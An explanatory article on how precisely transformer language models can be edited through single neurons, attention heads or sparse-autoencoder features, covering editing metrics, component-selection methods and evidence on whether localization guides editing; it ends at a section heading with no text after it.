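# How precisely can a language model be edited by changing single neurons, features or attention heads?

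## What is an edit to a model component, and when is it precise?

Model editing means changing what a trained language model does without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set by training. Further training changes many weights at once, with little control over what else changes in the model's behavior. Editors therefore look for a smaller part that they can change by itself, called a component, such as a single neuron, an attention head, or a "feature" that a second network has found inside the first.

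An edit is precise if it changes the intended fact or behaviour and little else. Any other change is an off-target effect. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an out-of-date model that completes "The next host city of the Olympic Games is" with "Tokyo", when its owner wants "Los Angeles". Changing that one completion is fairly easy. But the edited model should also answer "Los Angeles" when the question is rephrased, and its answers to questions that depend on the host city should change to match. Its answer to "How often are the Olympic Games held?" should still be "Every 4 years".

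### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every token position the model carries a running vector, the **residual stream**. It starts as a list of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer adds to it twice, once from its attention block and once from its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two steps like this, leaving out normalisation:

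$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector is a sum, and we can calculate how much each component directly contributed to the score for "Tokyo". This also makes editing harder, because whatever a component adds becomes part of the input to every later layer.

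An MLP layer contains thousands of **neurons**. A neuron has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. The model takes the dot product of the input vector with the residual stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The outcome is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

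Many recent models use a gated form, in which each neuron has two input vectors and the model multiplies their results to get the activation. The output side is the same as in the ungated form (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). In both forms, the text determines only the activation, which scales a fixed output vector. Multiplying an output vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it favours. For one neuron in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Pan and colleagues list "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai" among the top five tokens.

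**Attention heads** carry information from the words "Olympic Games" to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the city. MLP layers cannot do this because they work on each token position separately. A head's query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and its value and output matrices determine what the head copies from there and in what form. The head then adds the weighted sum of these transformed vectors to the residual stream at the current position.

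Features, the remaining kind of component, exist because neurons are often hard to label. A component is **polysemantic** if it responds or contributes to several unrelated concepts, and Avrahamy and colleagues describe most neurons and heads this way. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. For example, the GPT-J neuron could be labeled as responding to India, or to several cities and a state. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is **superposition**, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, changing one neuron will affect several concepts.

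A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, for instance the residual stream at some layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a_j = \sigma(x \cdot e_j + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j a_j f_j + b$$

The encoder direction $e_j$ detects entry $j$, and the decoder direction $f_j$, called the **feature**, is what that entry contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. Training penalises the distance between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and the total size of the $a_j$. The objective has no term for concepts, so whether a feature stands for one is an empirical question. The reconstruction is also never exact, which matters when editing the model through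 it.

### Changing weights and changing activations

A **weight edit** permanently alters the model's parameters. **Steering** alters activations while the model runs and leaves the weights as they were. What each amounts to depends on the component:

| Component | Steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Set or rescale its activation | Change its input vectors or its output vector |
| Attention head | Rescale or replace its output | Change the query and key matrices (where it copies from) or the value and output matrices (what it copies) |
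| SAE feature | Add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations | No weight of the model belongs to it; the change has to go into neurons or heads that write along its direction |

The simplest intervention is **ablation**, which switches a component off, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which zeroing neurons active mainly on Chinese text switched the model to English. Steering can also redirect a computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these neurons changes the model's output.

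A neuron adds its output vector scaled by its activation, so steering the activation changes only how much of that vector the neuron adds. Turning down a neuron that promotes "Tokyo" can weaken that old answer, but making the same neuron promote "Los Angeles" requires changing its output vector. Pan and colleagues pick a few neurons that contribute to the old answer and add a learned vector to the output vector of each.

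*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, an older, coarser method that is still widely used. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP layer, which shifts every neuron's output vector in that layer by some multiple of the same vector. Methods presented as more precise are usually compared with ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once across several layers.

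Changing activations sometimes has the same effect as changing weights. For example, zeroing a neuron's activation on every input is equivalent to permanently setting its output vector to zero. But steering can also be applied only to certain inputs. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) edit facts without changing any weights. A detector checks whether a prompt falls within the scope of the edit, and their method shifts the model's activations, over a range of layers, only if it does. The precision of such an edit depends largely on the detector. A weight edit, by contrast, is present on every input, and whether it has an effect depends on what the residual stream contains.

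Papers use "steering" in different ways, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to both temporary and permanent changes. Limiting the word to temporary changes is more useful when judging precision, because an edit that someone can switch off for unrelated prompts can pass the test more easily than one that is always on.

### Did the edit take?

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. In the example, the old fact is (the Olympic Games, next host city, Tokyo), and the edit replaces Tokyo ($o$) with Los Angeles ($o^*$). A prompt states the subject and relation, and the model should supply the object.

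**Edit success** is the share of edits after which the model gives $o^*$. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the KnowEdit benchmark, includes paraphrases in this measure, so the model must also answer "Los Angeles" to "Which city will host the next Olympics?" Other work reports paraphrases separately. Papers also differ in what they count as success, which can make their scores hard to compare. KnowEdit requires the new object to be the model's top answer, while Meng and colleagues, on their CounterFact dataset, require only that it be more probable than the old one.

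**Portability** means that facts that follow from the edit change too. After the edit, "Is the next Olympic Games hosted in Tokyo?" should get "No", and a question about the host country should get the United States. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test them. The tests combine the edited fact with another fact, use an alias for the subject, or check logical implications (if A is B's sibling, B is A's). Some edits should have many more consequences than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change which country the Colosseum is in and the language people speak in Rome, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change very little.

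Editing methods score much lower on portability than on edit success. On KnowEdit's set of counterfactual edits to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, ROME scored 98.6 percent on edit success and 55.9 percent on portability. A model can evidently learn to produce "Los Angeles" after the right words without changing its related answers to match.

### Did anything else change?

**Locality** (some papers call it specificity) is the share of unrelated answers that an edit leaves unchanged. Write $M$ for the model before the edit, $M'$ for the model after it, and $D_{\text{loc}}$ for a set of prompts that the edit should not affect. Then:

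$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{(s', r') \sim D_{\text{loc}}}\; \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_y P_{M'}(y \mid s', r') = \arg\max_y P_M(y \mid s', r')\Big]$$

The measure counts how often the edited model gives the same top answer as the original model. An unchanged wrong answer therefore counts as a success, which is sensible because the edit did not cause the error.

Checking only the top answer hides smaller shifts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how far the probability of the newly inserted object moves on an unrelated prompt, as a fraction of the furthest it could have moved, and subtracts that fraction from 1. Suppose "Los Angeles" rises from 2 to 26 percent on a question about another sporting event, while the correct city remains the top answer at 60 percent. The formula above gives that prompt the full score, while this one gives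 it $1 - 0.24/0.98$, or about 0.76.

How precise an edit appears then depends on which prompts go into $D_{\text{loc}}$. Randomly chosen facts are a poor choice because damage is more likely on prompts closely related to the edit. Meng and colleagues found that on an older question-answering test, which draws its unrelated facts from a very large pool, every editor scored between 23 and 25 percent, about the same as the unedited model.

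One way to test whether an edit leaves unrelated facts alone is to keep the relation and change the subject. After an edit to the host city of the Olympics, for example, the prompt could be "The next host city of the Asian Games is". CounterFact uses a more demanding version, in which the neighbouring subjects share the old object. If an edit makes the model place Paris outside France, the test checks whether the model still places Marseille in France. Choosing such neighbours takes some knowledge of the world. The Paralympics share a host city with the Olympics, so that answer should change with the edit, and a test that listed it as unrelated would count a correct change as an error.

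The other is to keep the subject and change the relation, as in "How often are the Olympic Games held?" Cohen and colleagues call this relation specificity, and give the example that adding a sibling for Prince should not change the model's answer about who his mother is. They also test whether the model still names the siblings it named before the edit. In the typical failure, the edited model answers "Los Angeles" to almost any question about the Olympics.

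An editing method can preserve a model's answers to unrelated prompts but disturb its answers to other questions about the edited subject, or the reverse. Cao and colleagues report both kinds of score for Llama 2 7B, with 120 edits for each. ROME scored 0.91 on CounterFact's unrelated prompts but 0.53 on prompts about the same subject with another relation, and MEMIT scored 0.94 and 0.41. The two scores come from different datasets, so part of the gap might reflect harder questions. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because a method that puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights shows the opposite pattern, with scores of 0.34 and 0.86. A claim of "high locality" therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used. In the three KnowEdit datasets that Pan and colleagues use, for example, less than 1 percent of the locality prompts are about a different subject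 from the edit.

**Fluency** measures how varied the model's text is, as a weighted average of the entropy of its two-word and three-word sequences, $-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$, where $f(k)$ is how often sequence $k$ occurs. A model that continues with "Los Angeles Los Angeles Los Angeles" scores low. The measure detects little besides repetition. Meng and colleagues measured almost identical scores for ROME and a constrained form of fine-tuning (621.9 and 621.4), but 15 volunteers who compared text from the two methods found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

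### Why the measures only work together

An edit that does nothing has a locality of 100 percent, because $M'$ and $M$ are then the same model and their top answers agree on every prompt.

An editor can score well on locality while failing to make the edit. One KnowEdit task is to make a model answer "I don't know" to questions about private information. On this task, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* reports 0 percent edit success and 100 percent locality for SERAC, a method that keeps edits in a separate memory and leaves the original model alone. On CounterFact, unedited GPT-2 XL beat every editor on neighbouring subjects, with 78.1 percent against 75.4 for ROME, but it gave the new answer the higher probability in only 22.2 percent of cases. Pan and colleagues therefore treat locality scores as invalid where edit success is low.

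A failed edit can still do harm, however. On the same private-information task, another editor, MEND, never installed the new answer (0 on edit success) but still disturbed nearly all the others (5.3 on locality). Other edits install the new answer but also force it onto unrelated prompts. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J on CounterFact scored 100 percent on the edited prompts but only 10.3 percent on neighbouring subjects.

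Meng and colleagues deal with this by taking the harmonic mean of the scores on the edited prompt, its paraphrases and the neighbours, which stays low if any one of the three is low. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 30.5 on this measure, compared with 41.7 under an ordinary average, and ROME scores 89.2. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports the usual measures, with separate scores for rewriting and rephrasing, but its overall score is a plain average of the rescaled results. An edit with no effect can still score high on locality and fluency, which raises a plain average, so the separate scores are more informative.

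## How are the components to edit chosen?

GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has about 300,000 neurons, and an editor usually wants to change only a few of them. A **selector** is a method that scores components by their role in one fact or behaviour, so that the editor can choose the highest-scoring ones. The most direct way to score a component is to change it and measure how the model's answer changes. That takes at least one run of the model per component, so most selectors try to approximate the resulting ranking with less computation.

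### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where ROME should edit. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model normally, store all its activations, and record the probability of the right answer $o$ ("Seattle").
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and run the model again. The model now has much less information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" drops to $P_*(o)$.
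3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but set one activation $h$ back to its clean value and let the later layers recompute.

The score, called the indirect effect, is how much of the right answer returns:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

On 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL normally completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

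Each restored activation needs its own run, and Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 points to restore, so tracing one fact takes about 4,800 runs. Tracing every neuron at just one token would take about 3 million runs. According to *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers usually apply tracing to hidden states rather than neurons because tracing neurons takes so much computation.

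Tracing also has trouble with small effects. Restoring the output of one MLP layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also restores a window of layers for this reason, in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing can therefore identify a token and a range of layers, but ten layers of GPT-2 XL still contain 64,000 neurons.

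The noise affects only the subject, so a component that processes the relation ("is in downtown") without using the subject has the same activation in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring that activation changes nothing, so the component scores zero however much the answer depends on it. Pan and colleagues think this focus on the subject is why models edited with ROME often give the new answer to other questions about the same subject. Hase and colleagues doubt that a strong trace marks a good layer to edit.

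### Direct contribution

Because the final residual vector is a sum, one can simply read off each neuron's own term. Pan and colleagues do this at the last token of the prompt. For neuron $i$ and answer token $t$, with $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, the score is the activation times the output vector's projection onto the answer:

$$c_i(t) = a_i(x)\,(W_U v_i)_t$$

To choose which neurons to edit for the fact that Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, Pan and colleagues give GPT-J a prompt with the subject and the relation. They multiply each neuron's activation at the last token by the neuron's projection onto "India". The top neuron, number 13,423 in layer 17, scores 3.291, and the next two score 1.638 (layer 20) and 1.359 (layer 14). Scoring all the neurons takes only one forward pass. The method selects the five highest-scoring neurons for each token of the answer, leaving out the last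 three layers because editing those made the model's text much more repetitive.

The top neuron is the one described earlier, which promotes "Delhi" and "Mumbai". "India" is not among its top five tokens, so the neuron must promote both cities more strongly than the correct answer. It would probably also score well for facts about many other Indian citizens. A high score for the right token doesn't mean that the neuron is specific to the fact.

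Cao and colleagues use a version that takes the competition between tokens into account. They compare the log-probability of the answer $y$ just before and just after a component adds its output $c$ to the residual stream $h$:

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

Because probabilities sum to 1, a component that helps "Delhi" more than "India" gets less credit here, and may even get a negative score.

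Both versions leave out indirect effects. Suppose a neuron writes useful information at the token "Hegde", and an attention head later copies it to the end of the prompt. Pan and colleagues' formula doesn't count that neuron's contribution, because it only covers the last token. A neuron whose output matters mainly as input to later layers also gets a low score. Pan and colleagues found that their chosen neurons were mostly in higher layers than the ones ROME and MEMIT edit. But a direct-effect score would favour higher layers wherever the model stored the fact, so this finding is weak evidence about where facts are stored.

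### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to a neuron's activation is how fast the probability would change if the activation moved slightly. It includes indirect effects because it counts every path through the later layers. However, it can be misleading because it only describes small changes. If the neuron is already so active that a bit more makes no difference, the gradient is near zero even though switching the neuron off would ruin the answer.

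Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, dealt with this by averaging the slope over a path. They moved the activation from zero to its actual value $\bar a_i$ and added up the gradients on the way, using 20 steps in practice:

$$\text{Attr}(i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar a_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar a_i\right)}{\partial a_i}$$

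Dai and colleagues scored the neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, using several phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. They then dropped neurons that appeared for too few of the phrasings, since those probably reflected the wording. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact and took 13.3 seconds per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the last filter until each relation averaged between two and five neurons.

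If only one neuron moves along the path, the integral is exactly $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, the effect of zeroing that neuron. Approximating it with twenty gradient steps is then slower than ablating the neuron directly. Scaling many neurons together takes less compute because each backward pass gives all their gradients, but the scores then only approximate each neuron's own effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that treating every attention head separately takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

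*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) still uses a variant of integrated gradients as its baseline for finding knowledge neurons, and judges it the best method available. Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same facts as causal tracing. Causal tracing had singled out the subject's last token and the middle MLP layers, but the high scores from integrated gradients were scattered. Those scores aren't necessarily wrong, but an editor who relied on them would change different parts of the model.

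### Attribution patching

Activation patching is a relative of causal tracing that uses a second prompt instead of noise. Take "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with San Francisco. Let $M$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". One runs the first prompt but replaces a component's activation $a$ with its activation $a'$ from the second. With $\delta = a' - a$, the effect is

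$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

This again takes one run per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a straight-line estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla_a M$$

It takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients, whatever the number of components.

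The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with real patching for the connections between components and found that they correlated weakly with the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overestimated them about twofold. Zhang and Wang found average errors of between 7 and 69 percent of the full range of true effects for the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching and 27th by the estimate, so someone who edited the top 20 by estimate would have missed it.

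Kramár and colleagues trace such misses to two causes. The first is saturation, which is common in attention. If a head already gives almost all its weight to one token, small changes have almost no effect and the gradient is near zero, even when the full swap would move the weight to another token. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only after that step, fixes most of these cases and takes less compute than two more forward passes.

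The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate is 0.1 and the neuron drops far down the list. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results, which adds one backward pass per layer.

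Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$. This moved the GPT-2 head from 27th to 12th. $H$ needs to cover the rest of the network, because when they used only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the errors grew to over 750 percent, worse than with no correction.

A newer method measures a few effects exactly and uses them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's estimated effect tends to repeat from prompt to prompt. On factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 percent. On a task that involves identifying which person a sentence refers to, the same approach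 increased one model's error by 52 percent.

Researchers usually guard against errors in attribution patching by using it to rank components and then testing the top ones with activation patching. This removes components with inflated scores, but it cannot recover a component whose estimate was so low that nobody tested it.

### Probing and contrastive scoring

Some selectors need no gradients and no interventions, only activations. **Probing** is common for attention heads. To find heads connected with truthfulness, for example, one collects each head's output $z_h(x)$ on statements labelled true or false and trains a small classifier on it:

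$$p_h(x) = \text{sigmoid}(w_h \cdot z_h(x) + b_h)$$

One method trains a small classifier on each attention head's output and scores the head by the classifier's accuracy on statements held out of training. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) chose heads this way to steer a model towards truthful answers. The method requires one forward pass per statement and one small classifier per head, which is little computation even for a model with a thousand heads.

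An accurate classifier shows that the head's output contains the information, but not that the model uses it there. Because heads all read from the same residual stream, many may contain some information about a concept while only a few affect the answer.

**Contrastive scoring** compares average activations on prompts that have some property ($\mathcal{P}^+$) with those on prompts that lack it ($\mathcal{P}^-$):

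$$\delta_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in \mathcal{P}^+} a_j(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in \mathcal{P}^-} a_j(x)$$

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) scores each neuron by the difference in its activation between two sets of prompts, measured at the last token. It keeps the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest differences in either direction. This takes one forward pass per prompt. If the two sets match well, the subtraction removes neurons that respond to what the prompts share, such as grammar. Any accidental difference between the sets, for example in length or tone, still affects the score.

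Dai and colleagues' results show why the subtraction helps. Their baseline picked neurons by activation alone, without gradients. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.47 percent, compared with 29.03 percent for the knowledge neurons, which were picked using integrated gradients. The baseline neurons' activations averaged 2.47 on text that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random text, while the knowledge neurons' averaged 0.49 and −0.02. The difference between the two kinds of text was about twice as large for the knowledge neurons, so a contrastive score would have ranked them higher despite their lower activations.

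A neuron can respond to the right concept and still have no influence on the answer. To account for influence, the difference in activation can be multiplied by the gradient, which is again the attribution patching formula. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project that took one person about 20 hours, tried this on the Dallas and San Francisco prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Patching the single best neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt from near zero to 15.4 percent. The formula predicted the effect of patching a few neurons accurately but overestimated the effect of patching larger sets.

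### Single scores and joint effects

That overshoot is a problem for all of these selectors, since they score components one at a time and most edits change several. If two components change together, their joint effect is approximately

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \Delta_i + \Delta_j + \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

The effect of editing two components together depends partly on how each alters the effect of the other, which their individual scores don't measure. If two neurons both promote "India" and either is enough to produce that answer, ablating one changes almost nothing, so both get low scores, yet ablating both removes the answer. Direct contributions add up exactly within one run of the model, but changing an early neuron also changes the activations of later ones, so the old scores no longer apply.

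Measuring every pair is rarely practical, because 1,000 components form about 500,000 pairs. More accurate individual scores don't solve this problem, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang note about their own corrections. In practice, researchers choose a set of components by their individual scores and then test the whole set.

### Current practice: circuits of neurons

A circuit is the set of components, with the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made circuits about 100 times smaller by building them from neurons' activations rather than the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Earlier comparisons had used those coordinates, which Arora and colleagues argue are the wrong units because each one mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Many researchers had built circuits from SAE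 features because they thought that circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful.

They score neurons with a method called RelP, which resembles attribution patching but takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. For each prompt, the copy keeps the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function fixed at their current values. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, so that the shared effect isn't counted twice. The score is then

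$$\text{RelP}(i) = \delta_i \, \frac{\partial M_{\text{copy}}}{\partial a_i}$$

Computing the score takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the experiments. But because the attention weights are held fixed, the score leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends.

The first test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Arora and colleagues took the $k$ highest-scoring neurons as the circuit $C$ and set all other neurons to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

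$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. Testing the neurons together includes the interactions that individual scores leave out. But choosing between two verb forms is much simpler than most behaviours people want to edit.

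Their second test was closer to an edit. They asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They had no second prompt to compare, so they measured each activation from zero. They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 percent of the total score of the model's top five answers. From these, they picked by hand the 23 whose machine-written descriptions seemed most meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital".

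Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, mostly in the way one would expect from their labels. For example, when Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering just one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, although all its neurons had passed the same threshold. Perhaps some of the 234 neurons that they set aside have the same function as this group, or perhaps the group's effect was too small to change the top answer.

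## Does finding where a behaviour arises show where to edit it?

People who edit models usually assume that the components a selector scores highest are also the best ones to change. To replace "Tokyo" with "Los Angeles", for example, they look for where the model stores "Tokyo" and write the new city there. Overwriting the old fact at its source should change the answer to every question that depends on it and leave other facts unchanged.

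Even a perfect method for finding where a behaviour arises would not show that the edit has to be made there, because an edit somewhere else might work just as well. Checking this requires editing other places too, which researchers often don't do. For instance, Dai and colleagues suppressed and amplified their knowledge neurons and saw the model's answers change. Hase and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind can't show whether edits elsewhere in the network could have produced the same change.

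### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. They wanted to know whether an edit works better at a layer where causal tracing finds a large effect. They put both quantities on a scale that ends at 1. The rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

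$$\text{Rewrite} = \frac{P_{M'}(o^*) - P_M(o^*)}{1 - P_M(o^*)}$$

Adding noise to the subject lowers the probability. The tracing score is the share of this loss that restoring five neighbouring MLP layers recovers.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on facts with a strong trace there. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Many facts had their strongest traces well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit (4 to 9), for example at layers 16 to 20. ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was still 99 percent.

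Hase and colleagues also predicted the rewrite score with a linear regression. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8 percent. This result is less decisive than it looks, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer except the last. Much of the variance therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain.

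Their later experiments address this problem. They added MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried five editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one that the model already knew. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was hardly any use even for erasing a fact, where one would expect the storage place to matter most.

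Tracing helped most in fact forcing, a task Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. The model gets a prompt with noise added to the subject, and the edit has to make it give the original, correct answer. When the editing method was fine-tuning, the tracing score explained an extra 3 percent of the variance, compared with about 1.5 percent in the other tasks. This edit has no practical use, and even here, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

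Tracing can still serve as a general guide. Meng and colleagues averaged their traces over many facts, and the average pointed to the subject's last token, which is a good place to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports the same for a different kind of model, where edits worked best at the subject's last token and much worse at tokens after the subject. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but weren't identical, so the researchers chose layers by trying edits and measuring the results. Tracing doesn't identify which layer to edit for each individual fact, such as layer 5 for one and layer 17 for another.

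### Random attention heads

Causal tracing might simply be a poor selector. A test with attention heads and probes suggests that the problem is more general. It starts from inference-time intervention, the method that Li, Patel and colleagues used to steer a model towards truthful answers. In the version that *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines, the model is Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 heads, and the data are 817 questions that people often get wrong. The method uses probing to pick 16 heads. For each one it finds the direction $u_h$ from the average output on false answers to the average output on true answers. While the model writes, it shifts the head's output $z_h$ along that direction:

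$$z_h \leftarrow z_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h u_h$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The main score multiplies how truthful the model's answers are by how informative they are, since a model could avoid falsehoods by never answering.

Initial results suggested that the choice of heads mattered a great deal. The researchers steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. The probed heads scored much higher than the random sets ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

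But the same activations had determined both which heads to pick and which vectors to add. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, its vector is mostly noise, so steering may fail even if the head is a good place to intervene. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit for each set of heads.

To find it, the researchers replaced the fixed vectors with trained ones. They used rank-one LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors. For a set $S$ of heads in one layer, the trained edit adds this to the residual stream:

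$$\langle a, z \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

$W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, and $b_h$ replaces the steering vector. The vector $a$ sets the strength according to $z$, the concatenated outputs of all the layer's heads. Keeping $b_h$ at zero for every head outside $S$ restricts the edit to $S$. This is a weight edit, but it acts like steering whose strength depends on the text.

Training used pairs of answers to the same question, one truthful ($y^+$) and one not ($y^-$). It pushed the edited model to favour the truthful answer more than the original model had, up to a fixed margin:

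$$\log \frac{P_{M'}(y^+)}{P_M(y^+)} - \log \frac{P_{M'}(y^-)}{P_M(y^-)} \;\to\; \frac{1}{2\tau}$$

The margin keeps the edit from changing the model more than necessary. With all 1,024 heads available, this training produced answers that were almost always both truthful and informative, which the researchers treated as the best achievable result. Restricting the edit to the 16 probed heads gave nearly the same score, as did restricting it to sets of 16 random heads, including those that had failed with the fixed vectors.

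Training sixteen heads might give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers also picked 24 heads at random and found the best edit for each one alone. The edits to five of these heads each matched fine-tuning with all the heads, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy. If editing any one of several unrelated heads can make the model truthful, a successful edit to one head is not evidence that the model stores truthfulness there.

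The choice of head still matters when the edit is this small, since the other 19 heads did not match full fine-tuning, but probing did not help make that choice. Because $a$ reads the outputs of every head in the layer, a "single-head" edit can also use information from the other heads. The score doesn't cover text unrelated to the questions, so some heads might still allow more local edits than others. The probed heads kept a slight advantage on a multiple-choice test, where the model only had to rank given answers, so they may have more to do with distinguishing true answers from false ones than with generating text.

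### Facts planted in a known place

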